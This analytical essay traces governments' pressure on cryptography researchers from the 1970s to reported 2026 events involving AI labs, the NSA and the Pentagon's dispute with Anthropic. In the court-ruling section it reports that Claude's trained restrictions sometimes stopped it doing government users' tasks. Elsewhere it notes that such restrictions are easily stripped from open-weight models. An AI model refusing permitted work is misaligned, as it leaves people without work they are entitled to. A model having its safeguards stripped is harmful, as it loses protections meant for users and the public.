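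In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, concluded that using the export rules to stop private researchers from publishing ideas about cryptography would violate the First Amendment. The government did not release this opinion for about two years, so most researchers kept worrying that it could use the rules against them.

Officials did have power over people who applied for patents. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on an encryption device, which meant he could be prosecuted for describing his own work. His chancellor protested in public, and the patent office withdrew the order in June. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle also received a secrecy order that April, on the Phaserphone, a cheap scrambler for voice calls. They got it lifted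 in October, after a campaign in the press and in Congress.

The MIT inventors escaped a secrecy order because RSA was already public when MIT applied for an American patent in December 1977, eight months after the memo. Publishing first also meant they could not patent it in most other countries.

### Inman's appeal and voluntary review

Admiral Bobby Ray Inman became director of the NSA the same month that Meyer wrote his letter. Earlier directors had avoided publicity, but Inman gave an interview to *Science* in 1978 and a public speech in January 1979. He argued that open research on codes could teach foreign governments to choose better ones and could expose weaknesses in American ones. He wanted to discuss the problem with researchers. He also raised the possibility of a law letting the government restrict a small core of dangerous papers.

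The NSA also tried to use research funding. In 1980 the National Science Foundation, which pays for much American university research, told Adleman that the NSA wanted to fund part of his latest proposal. Adleman refused because he feared the agency could then classify his results. A university researcher could turn down this kind of money and carry on with other grants, but a company that depends on government contracts would find it harder to refuse.

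Inman's appeal led to a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and university officials, with the NSA's general counsel among its members. In February 1981 it recommended voluntary prepublication review. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography, and the agency would quickly return them with any objections and the reasons for them. If the two sides disagreed, a five-person committee would advise them. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Authors could refuse to send a paper, and they could publish regardless of the committee's advice.

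Davida, a member of the group, dissented. He thought that restraints would damage research and that the NSA had not shown it needed them.

Researchers sent papers to the NSA throughout the 1980s, and the agency seldom asked for changes. The arrangement caused little conflict partly because it required little of anyone. It was much less effective when the NSA did object. In 1989 Xerox showed the agency a paper on fast encryption methods by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher. The company agreed to the NSA's request not to publish it, but the paper had already gone to outside reviewers. One of them passed it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

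In that case the company gave in at once, and the paper came out only because other people had copies.

Secrecy orders still caused trouble. In January 1987, at the Army's request, the patent office put one on an identification method that Shamir and two colleagues had developed in Israel and already presented at conferences in several countries. The office withdrew the order within weeks, reportedly with the NSA's help. By then the agency's cryptographers evidently understood better than the Army that there was no point in classifying a method that was already public.

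### What the British already had

In December 1997 GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, revealed that its own staff had invented public-key cryptography first. James Ellis worked out in 1970 that it was possible. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had just joined, found a method almost identical to RSA in 1973. Malcolm Williamson found the equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's key exchange the next year. GCHQ told the NSA but otherwise kept the work secret, and made little use of it because the computers of the day were too slow.

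Secrecy gave the two agencies a lead of about three or four years, and then university researchers who knew nothing of the British work made the same discoveries. Any government that tries to keep a mathematical idea to itself by silencing the people who have it may face the same problem. Silencing the researchers at Stanford and MIT would have lowered *q*, the chance that rivals get the technology anyway, but only for a while, because other people were close. Merkle had invented his own key-exchange method as a student at Berkeley before Diffie and Hellman published theirs.

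### PGP, Bernstein and the export rules

Most people can use published mathematics only after someone builds it into a product, and in the 1980s and 1990s the government concentrated on products. A company needed a licence to sell encryption software abroad, and in practice could get one easily only if the keys were short. Netscape sold its browser with 128-bit keys to Americans and 40-bit keys to foreigners, even though the RSA paper was by then in university libraries. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a message encrypted with the foreign version in eight days, using the spare capacity of about 120 workstations.

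Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, avoided licences altogether. In 1991 he wrote PGP, a free program that put strong encryption on ordinary personal computers. He hurried to finish it because of a Senate bill that would have pressed companies to keep messages readable by the government. A friend put copies on American computer networks, and people abroad had it within days. Customs investigated whether Zimmermann had exported a weapon. The investigation lasted three years and ended in January 1996 without charges.

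Zimmermann avoided prison and his program kept spreading, so his is the best single case for the view that publishing protects a developer. But he spent three years under criminal investigation, and the government decided when to end it. He was also one man with a small program, and a company with investors and employees to pay might have settled in the first month.

The export rules had become hard to defend by then. In 1994 the State Department told the engineer Philip Karn that he could export a cryptography textbook containing source code but not a floppy disk with the same code. MIT Press used this distinction in 1995 to publish PGP's source code as a book. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it.

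As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 the State Department told him that he needed a licence to publish it, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled in his favour several times, and in May 1999 an appeals court agreed, by two votes to one, that the licensing system was a prior restraint on speech. The court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case with more judges, but the rehearing never happened because the government changed the licensing rules first.

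Under the regulations of January 2000, companies could export most encryption products after a single technical review. People could post encryption source code online without review if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Through this small requirement, officials learned of each release as it happened.

It is hard to say how much publishing contributed to this victory. Bernstein's case threatened the rules, but American software companies were also losing sales, and a 1999 survey found 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. Members of Congress from both parties were backing a bill to relax the controls. Publishing also contributed indirectly, by helping to make the foreign products possible. The new rules came 23 years after *New Directions in Cryptography*.

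After 2000 the NSA looked for other ways to read encrypted communications. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former contractor, described a programme costing about $250 million a year to influence commercial products, partly by weakening encryption standards. That December, Reuters reported that RSA, the company founded by the three MIT inventors, had accepted $10 million from the NSA to make a suspect method the default in one of its products. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened anything. Although its algorithm had been public for 36 years, the NSA could still gain from influencing what the company sold.

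### The findings of 2026

AI models became good at mathematics in 2026, and therefore at finding flaws in codes. Some of the results were published in the usual way. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on the HAWK digital signature scheme and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. On November 30, Anthropic published more research, on the mathematics of lattices, which underlies many of the new codes meant to withstand quantum computers. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that outside cryptographers judged the lattice work interesting but no threat to cryptography in use.

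Other results stayed private. On December 2 the NSA and two other federal offices announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". The offices saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA also told them to find and remove several methods that the government doesn't approve, including some that many websites use.

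Nobody in the government said which codes had the new weaknesses, so people guessed. Soghoian, an independent security researcher and a critic of the NSA, collected the hints. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, which had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affected both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, a newer public-key method with shorter keys. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that someone had found an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source he trusted that one of these curves was "broken", though cryptographers call a code broken if any attack on it beats trying every key, even if the attack is impractical. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the announcements.

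Bitcoin, which depends on elliptic curves, lost more than 20 percent of its value, according to *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026). Soghoian worries that panic will push organisations into rushed upgrades that knock out important systems. The nuclear record shows this harm from secrecy less clearly, because almost nobody had nuclear weapons. Hundreds of millions of people use these codes, and they have to decide what to do without knowing what is wrong.

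### What the companies said and what others said about them

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on December 5 that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They were also adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used codes. They wrote that the new quantum-resistant standards were unaffected and that both companies planned to move their own systems to them by mid-2027.

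They did not mention a pause, and public reports of one rely on unnamed sources. The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI in recent weeks to stop their cryptography research. According to Faisal's (2026) summary, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency also wanted the companies to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it.

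Reuters went further on December 6, in a story that appeared in The Jerusalem Post as *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Two people familiar with the matter told its reporters that Google had paused as well. Google had brought its cryptography research almost to a standstill in November, and one of the two said that Anthropic had been in a holding pattern since October. They also described rules that the NSA was considering and had shown to the companies:

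- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant code-breaking discovery made with AI.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in codes with commercial models.

Reuters could not establish whether the NSA meant these as formal requirements, who would enforce them, or how widely they would apply. The companies have publicly adopted a version of the third by adding safeguards to their models.

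In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, an Axios report from the same day, VandeHei (2026) described the discoveries slightly differently. He wrote that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. He also reported that the companies had been in secret talks with the administration since the summer, but he was unsure whether all of them had agreed to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, because the labs are responsible for their own security. VandeHei approved of how the government had handled the matter.

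On December 8 the NSA said publicly that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports", according to the Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). It said it was working with the companies to protect them from foreign spies who were "actively targeting" their technology and people. This broad denial doesn't rule out a narrow pause on code-breaking, since an agency that had asked for one could still believe it was not slowing technology in general. None of the three companies has described what it agreed to, though doing so could settle the matter.

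On a podcast released on December 6, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called cryptography a huge national security issue and said he expected the government to set the plan and the rules, including the order of events, how to check new algorithms, and who sees what and when. *OpenAI's Altman says US government to oversee cryptography* (Kitson, 2026) quotes him describing this as a decision that "the government correctly has decided they get to make". He told the hosts that encryption was something of a special case because the government's interest in it was so strong.

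Few executives have conceded so much in public. The concession is harder to take as free consent because OpenAI depends on the government's goodwill for its other releases. It had delayed one of its models that June at officials' request. Some people at Anthropic seem to have agreed less willingly. A source told Reuters that the company's researchers were extremely frustrated by the pause.

### Whether a pause can work

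Two days before Altman's podcast, Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor who shared the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, published an argument against slowing research, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She accepts most of what the companies announced. She welcomes closer coordination between the labs, national security agencies and researchers, and she thinks anyone who finds a flaw in a code that people use should disclose it carefully, so that others have time to fix it.

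Goldwasser objects to stopping the search for flaws. People trust a code because many experts have publicly tried and failed to break it, so fewer attempts give them less reason to trust it. She also argues that no one can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few labs. She has a financial interest in cryptography because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but researchers with nothing to sell have made the same argument since the 1970s. Anthropic and OpenAI also cited it in their joint statement, which is odd if they had already stopped this research at the NSA's request.

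The GCHQ story supports her. Independent researchers caught up with a secret discovery in about three years, when very few people outside government worked on codes. According to Wheatley, some experts in 2026 put the best Chinese models only about 90 days behind the American ones. If that is right, a pause that began in October may already have erased most of the United States' lead, unless Chinese labs have paused too.

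Soghoian calls the NSA's plan an attempt to nationalise encryption research, and he told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". He and other critics distrust the agency's motives because it both protects codes and breaks them. With a first look, it could use a flaw before anyone repaired it. Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding whether to reveal a software flaw or keep it secret already favours secrecy.

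The proposed clearances might do the most damage. Many researchers at the American labs are foreign citizens, who generally can't get them, so some would lose access to their own work. Governments often require clearances for people who work on secret government contracts, but they have rarely demanded them for theoretical science done with private money. The nearest precedent is in laser fusion, where the Atomic Energy Commission let a private company continue only under secrecy rules.

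There is still a case for the pause. A delay of a few months is useful if people spend it replacing weak codes, and the government did use the time to issue its warning. The labs hold the most capable models, and a flaw that takes an enormous amount of computing to find might stay out of others' reach for longer than 90 days. In the simple model, a request places almost no burden on the state. If that burden is 1 and keeping the discovery from rivals is worth 80, the request is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of rivals getting it by more than 1.25 percentage points. So Goldwasser's argument may be right about the long run but fail to persuade an agency focused on the next few months.

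### Why the requests worked this time

| | 1976 to 1978 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who held the results when officials stepped in | Readers of journals and of a popular magazine | Some staff at a few companies, and the government |
| What the results were | Better ways to keep messages secret | Weaknesses in codes that people already use |
| What officials tried | Secrecy orders on two patent applications, then an appeal to researchers | Private requests, then proposed rules |
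| What happened | Researchers kept publishing | The companies withheld their findings and reportedly paused |

The first row of the table supports the view that publishing protects a developer. Nobody could ask Diffie and Hellman to withhold a paper that libraries around the world already had. In 2026 the NSA needed perhaps a dozen executives to agree to its requests, and they all had reasons to stay on good terms with it. The companies had also made the requests easy to make by telling the government what they had found.

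The second row suggests another explanation, that the companies withheld the 2026 findings because they were dangerous and a university would have done the same. RSA helped people protect their messages, and the harm to the NSA was that foreign targets would become harder to read. Publishing a flaw in a code that banks and browsers rely on could hurt almost everyone at once. Most cryptographers, including Goldwasser, would keep such a flaw quiet for a while even if no official asked. Most open-source programmers also commonly hold back news of a security flaw until a fix is ready.

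Anthropic's behaviour fits the second explanation quite well. It published the attacks that affected no system in use and withheld the others. It published the lattice papers on November 30, at least a month after it had stopped new work, by one source's account. So whatever the NSA asked for did not stop all of the company's publishing about codes.

An older case helps separate the two explanations. While designing the 1975 standard, IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way to attack many ciphers by studying how small changes in a message change the scrambled result. They strengthened their design against it, and after discussions with the NSA, IBM kept the technique secret because the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it were revealed. Shamir and Eli Biham rediscovered it in Israel and published it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, an IBM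 designer, confirmed the story in 1994, after IBM had kept quiet for almost twenty years.

The NSA could already get a company to hold back an attack in the 1970s, without a new law, in the same years that it failed to stop two universities from publishing. Like the 2026 findings, IBM's discovery was dangerous and held by a single company, so it can't show which of the two mattered more. The case does show that a secret can outlast the reason for keeping it. A few months would have been enough to warn the designers of other ciphers, but IBM stayed silent until somebody else found the attack.

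The companies probably wanted to hold back their findings at first because the findings were dangerous. Because the companies kept their work closed, the NSA could also ask them to stop looking and propose that it get a first look at whatever they found next. Neither request would have worked on the researchers of 1977, who were scattered and were sending their work out by mail.

If a radically open lab's model found a flaw of this kind, publishing it at once would reveal it to criminals while most of the world still relied on the code. A careful lab would make an exception and delay publishing such flaws, as open-source projects do. But until it published, it would hold a secret that the government wanted, just as Anthropic and OpenAI did.

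Withholding the flaw might also achieve little if the lab had published the model that found it, because anyone with enough computing power could run the same search. Officials who understood this would want to test how well a model can break codes before the lab released its weights.

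## How governments treated closed and open AI developers in 2025 and 2026

The NSA could ask for a pause in code-breaking research because a few companies had not published their findings. Closed developers had other trouble with the government in 2025 and 2026. U.S. and Chinese officials were dealing with open developers in the same months, so the two groups can be compared.

US officials appear to have treated Anthropic, a closed developer, much more harshly than Chinese developers of open models. They threatened Anthropic, barred the military from using its models and temporarily barred foreigners from using them. They also considered four measures against Chinese open models but dropped them all. Much of the difference arose because officials wanted different things from the two groups, so it does not prove that publishing protects a developer.

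### The Pentagon's demand

Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a good relationship at first. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 they had their own versions, called Claude Gov. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military do things it forbids ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon finds and attacks targets without a human decision.

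In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and on fighting without human supervision. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that Claude couldn't yet fight reliably without human supervision, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written for. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

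Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had plenty of other vendors and none would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and everyone who worked with the department. Although that label would treat Claude as too dangerous to use, he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without restrictions.

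Amodei refused in public on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful in that time. This was the closest the government came to commandeering the company.

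Officials still wanted to use Anthropic's models. On March 4, the day Anthropic received formal notice that it was a security risk, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. Michael had written the case against the company. In April, the NSA began using Anthropic's new Mythos model, according to news reports that the court cites.

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

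The Biden administration had used the part of the Defense Production Act that lets officials collect information. Hegseth was probably threatening to use its central part, which lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, as agencies routinely do. Under the same part, the president can also make companies accept contracts and can allocate materials, services and facilities as he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War but has seldom used it since.

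Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, argues that the government's power under the Defense Production Act depends on what it demands. It is unclear whether the Act covers products that a company doesn't already make. By default, federal regulations let a company refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and courts are wary when agencies claim vast powers from unclear wording. Officials therefore have a stronger legal case when they demand an existing product.

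The last column of this table extends Rozenshtein's analysis, which was not about open developers, to a lab that has published its model under a permissive licence. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

| What officials might demand | Legal footing | If the lab had published the model |
|---|---|---|
| First place in the queue for the model | Well established | Little need, since the government can run its own copy |
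| The same model without contractual limits | Contested, but the Act's broad wording helps the government | No limits left to remove |
| A retrained model that refuses less | Weaker, because this looks like a new product | Officials can retrain it themselves |
| Use of the lab's computers | Broad wording, seldom used | No change |
| A new model built to order | Doubtful | No change |

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the second row, so publishing would have removed the reason for the officials' demand. It would not have protected the lab's computers or stopped officials from ordering the lab to build a new model.

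Forcing a company to retrain a model raises other legal problems. In 2015 and 2016 the FBI tried to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, and one judge refused to order it because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority. The Defense Production Act gives the president more explicit power than the law the FBI relied on. But if training a model is an editorial choice, forcing a company to remove the model's limits might compel the company to express values it rejects, and the courts have not settled that question.

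Rozenshtein thinks Hegseth didn't need to win in court as long as the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behaviour. A company that receives an order would probably obey under protest, since refusing is a crime, and ask a judge to suspend the order within days. Other leading labs had reportedly agreed to the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work by then, and Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to them for classified work. Anthropic didn't give in to the threat, which may have been a bluff, and Hegseth chose the supply chain label instead.

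He may have chosen it because he had those other vendors. In the simple model from the first section, a state that mainly wants to use a closed lab's models gains 34 by taking over the lab, because buying access gets it only a tenth of what it wants. If rival labs can supply 60 percent of it, the gain falls to −6. Competition made Anthropic less worth taking over but easier to punish, because the Pentagon could do without it.

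### Two laws and two rulings

The Pentagon relied on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. One, which grew out of a 2010 act, lets the secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary" might use the supplier's products to sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system. The other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its use.

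On August 27 Judge Rita Lin of the federal trial court in San Francisco struck down the label under the older law. She ruled that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them. Their whole justification was a four-page memorandum that Michael signed after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. In it he complained about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the law didn't authorise Hegseth to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, but she accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI vendor it liked.

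Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government in the other case, disagreed. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he says Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor it depends on reserves control over lawful uses.

The appeals court in Washington, the only court that hears challenges under the 2018 law, was more receptive to that concern. In April it let the label stand during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference during an active war. Anthropic had presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Karen Henderson called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular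 overreach" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026). The other two judges, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026).

On September 25 those two judges upheld the label, and Henderson dissented. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on AI regulation, so the company's free speech claim failed.

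The ruling depends on the meaning of "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive, and took "deny" to mean only declining to allow. A company that openly limits what its product will do can therefore be a supply chain risk. Henderson thought Congress meant deceptive acts by people trying to do harm. She warned that, on the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

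On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

Anthropic kept Claude, its staff and its right to sell to nearly everyone else, so the label is not in itself appropriation. But a government that can impose it on a supplier for refusing a contract term has a good and easy substitute for commandeering.

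### Whether Anthropic's control of the model mattered

In his memorandum, Michael gave Anthropic's control over Claude as a reason for the label. He wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

The evidence in Lin's court contradicted the claim about remote control. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, the company can't see the prompts, change the model or switch it off. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they use it. The government stopped relying on its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can see.

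The appeals court still thought control mattered, for other reasons. Katsas wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude during training and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. In the one such case that Lin describes, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Katsas also cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's part in it. Before the Pentagon applied the label, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection.

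Katsas then turned to the next model. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A copy that nobody can tamper with provides little assurance if it will be outdated in a year and the same company trains its replacement.

The Pentagon already had a copy of Claude running beyond Anthropic's reach, which is one of the things people expect from open weights, but it was not satisfied. The contract did not let it use the copy for every lawful purpose, and it depended on Anthropic for the next version. If Anthropic had published Claude under a permissive licence, there would have been no contractual limits to dispute. Officials could also have removed the trained restrictions. Uren (2026) says in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that researchers showed in May that this is quick and easy with open-weight models.

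Publishing would not have ended the Pentagon's dependence on the developer's next model. A radically open lab promises to release its next model too, but it still decides when to train it and for what purpose. If the Pentagon had built its systems around one lab's releases, it could make Katsas's point about that lab as well, though it would have less reason to because it could inspect and retrain each release. Grogan's argument that weights free a government from its vendor is therefore right about the current model but only partly right about future ones.

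### The order on foreign nationals

Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon in court when the Commerce Department's June 12 letter about foreign users led it to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The company could obey at once because every request went through systems it controlled. The department later reversed the ban on Fable, and officials approved a limited release of the company's strongest cybersecurity model. Customers got much of their access back, but officials had shown that they could stop a closed model already in use, which they could not have done with a published model.

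The same control over access let OpenAI stagger the release of GPT-5.6 that month when officials asked. A company that approves its customers one by one can let an official approve them too. In both cases the developer's control over access, which closed labs usually present as a safety measure, also gave the government a way to intervene.

The Pentagon had to fight over the contract for Claude Gov because the model ran on systems that Anthropic couldn't reach. The Commerce Department needed only a letter to deal with Fable, since Anthropic had access to the systems it ran on.

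### Four measures against Chinese models

In 2025 the Trump administration considered several ways to discourage Americans from using Chinese open models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four, citing people close to the administration.

- The Commerce Department thought about putting several Chinese labs on its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence.
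- The NSA and the White House cyber office considered a public warning about Chinese AI labs.
- The White House considered an executive order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- The Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open-source models.

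Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all four measures. The measures targeted the developers' suppliers and customers, the only parties Washington could reach.

An Entity List entry could still hurt an open developer, because it restricts sales of American chips and software to the company. The developer's published models would remain available, but it would struggle to train the next one. A foreign government can therefore weaken an open lab's ability to develop new models even if it can't take control of the lab.

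The push for restrictions resumed in July 2026, when Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Some opponents of restrictions, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by then, and American companies were increasingly choosing Chinese models because they were cheap and good. A source close to the administration told Axios that leading AI labs or their allies came to it every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, publicly accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

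The accusation that Moonshot had copied Fable 5 gave officials a new argument. Training one model on another's output is called distillation, and Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* explains that the administration accepted this as a normal way to make small, cheap models. It objected to distillation done secretly, on an industrial scale and through fake accounts. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table" for Chinese firms that did this. Because the alleged offence was theft from a closed lab, officials could punish Moonshot without opposing open weights in general. According to Uren, Dean Ball of OpenAI, whose company would gain from the accusation, wrote that he did not think distillation could explain how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed.

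Kimi K3 performed significantly below other frontier models at hacking, according to a British and American assessment published the same week. That weakened the security case for stopping it, even though it placed among the world's top three models in some general rankings.

### The industry letter and the August framework

On July 24, a group of companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's copy lists about 270 names. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from depending on one supplier and give cyber defenders tools as good as the attackers'. They admit that developers cannot control weights after releasing them and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft.

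The letter never mentions China or a government takeover. Most of the signatories use, host or sell services around open models, so they were defending their supply of models more than anyone's independence. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia signed, but Anthropic did not. OpenAI's and Google's signatures don't fit Sacks's description of closed labs united against open ones, although signing a letter commits a company to little, and it can still lobby against open models in private.

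The US government developed its policy on open American models in stages. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told Semafor and other reporters that the June executive order that created the voluntary review also included "open-source scanning and deconfliction". A senior official added that more action on Chinese open models might follow. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, had meanwhile proposed its own framework to the administration.

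The review framework followed in August. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that companies can voluntarily submit closed models and agree on security terms for the review with the government. The framework also states that it does not restrict open models once developers have released them.

That statement is a very small concession, because a government can't recall a released model anyway. The exemption Hess reported for American open-weight models helps a developer more because it applies before release. But both depend on an unpublished document that officials can rewrite. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear an oligopoly of closed labs more than competition from Chinese models. If he is right, American open labs are free partly because officials worry about market power, and they could lose that freedom under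 officials who worry more about security.

In July Uren thought it almost certain that some Chinese companies would end up on the Entity List. A month later Axios described the question of Chinese models as far from resolved. The results since then are clearer for American developers. Meta published Muse Spark Open in October, whereas the Pentagon's label under the 2018 law still applied to Anthropic in November. In the autumn Anthropic and other closed labs were also dealing with the NSA's request to pause cryptography research. In June the president had talked about taking public stakes in some closed labs.

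### What Beijing did with its open labs

China is the better test of how a government treats its own open developers, because most of the leading ones are Chinese. Uren reports that by late July Beijing was considering export controls that might cover new open-weight models. He expected the leadership, which has a reputation for intolerance, to lose patience with companies that release increasingly powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove.

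The companies had their own reasons to publish. Zixuan Li, a product director at Z.ai, said in November 2025 that openness was necessary to get people abroad to use the company's models. The government also gained influence and goodwill from the models' popularity.

China's draft export controls of October 16 were milder than Uren had feared. AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that they exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and that they would simplify licensing for open-source exports. American export rules also exempt published technology. The two governments' exemptions are nearly the same, probably because neither could enforce controls on technology that is already public. Unpublished models remain open to control in both countries, and DeepSeek and MiniMax had already gone through registration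 for their future releases.

Beijing may also have tried to control DeepSeek's employees. In March 2025, two months after R1 made DeepSeek famous, the technology news site The Information reported that some employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's parent was holding their passports. DeepSeek had published R1's weights and a paper explaining how it trained the model, so the secrets its staff still held were mostly know-how and plans.

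The report about passports is weak evidence of state control, because a company worried about leaks or poaching might take its researchers' passports without any official telling it to. If the state was behind it, the measure is a clear example of a government guarding what an open developer still had after publishing, its researchers. It would have restricted them personally while the company went on releasing models.

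### Why the two groups fared so differently

Anthropic differed from Moonshot and DeepSeek in ways other than publishing, and several of those differences could by themselves explain why governments treated the companies differently.

OpenAI also kept its best weights secret, but it signed its own Pentagon agreement within days of Anthropic's refusal and avoided the label. Lin thought officials punished Anthropic for criticising them, and Katsas thought they excluded it for rejecting a contract term. On either account, being closed was not enough to provoke the government's action, though it did put Anthropic in a position to refuse. If Anthropic had published its best model under a permissive licence, the defence secretary would have had no terms to object to, but Anthropic would have lost the means to keep the model out of autonomous weapons, which it was fighting to do.

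Every open developer that Washington considered acting against was Chinese, and it had no power to take over a Chinese company. Its failure to act against Moonshot is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat an American lab that published the world's best model. No American lab has tried this, and OpenAI and Meta, the best-known American publishers of weights, both withheld stronger models.

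The open models were also weaker, especially at hacking. Officials may have left them alone because they weren't yet worth stopping, or because officials respect openness. The events of 2025 and 2026 fit both explanations. To tell which is right, we would need to see how officials respond when an American lab publishes a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

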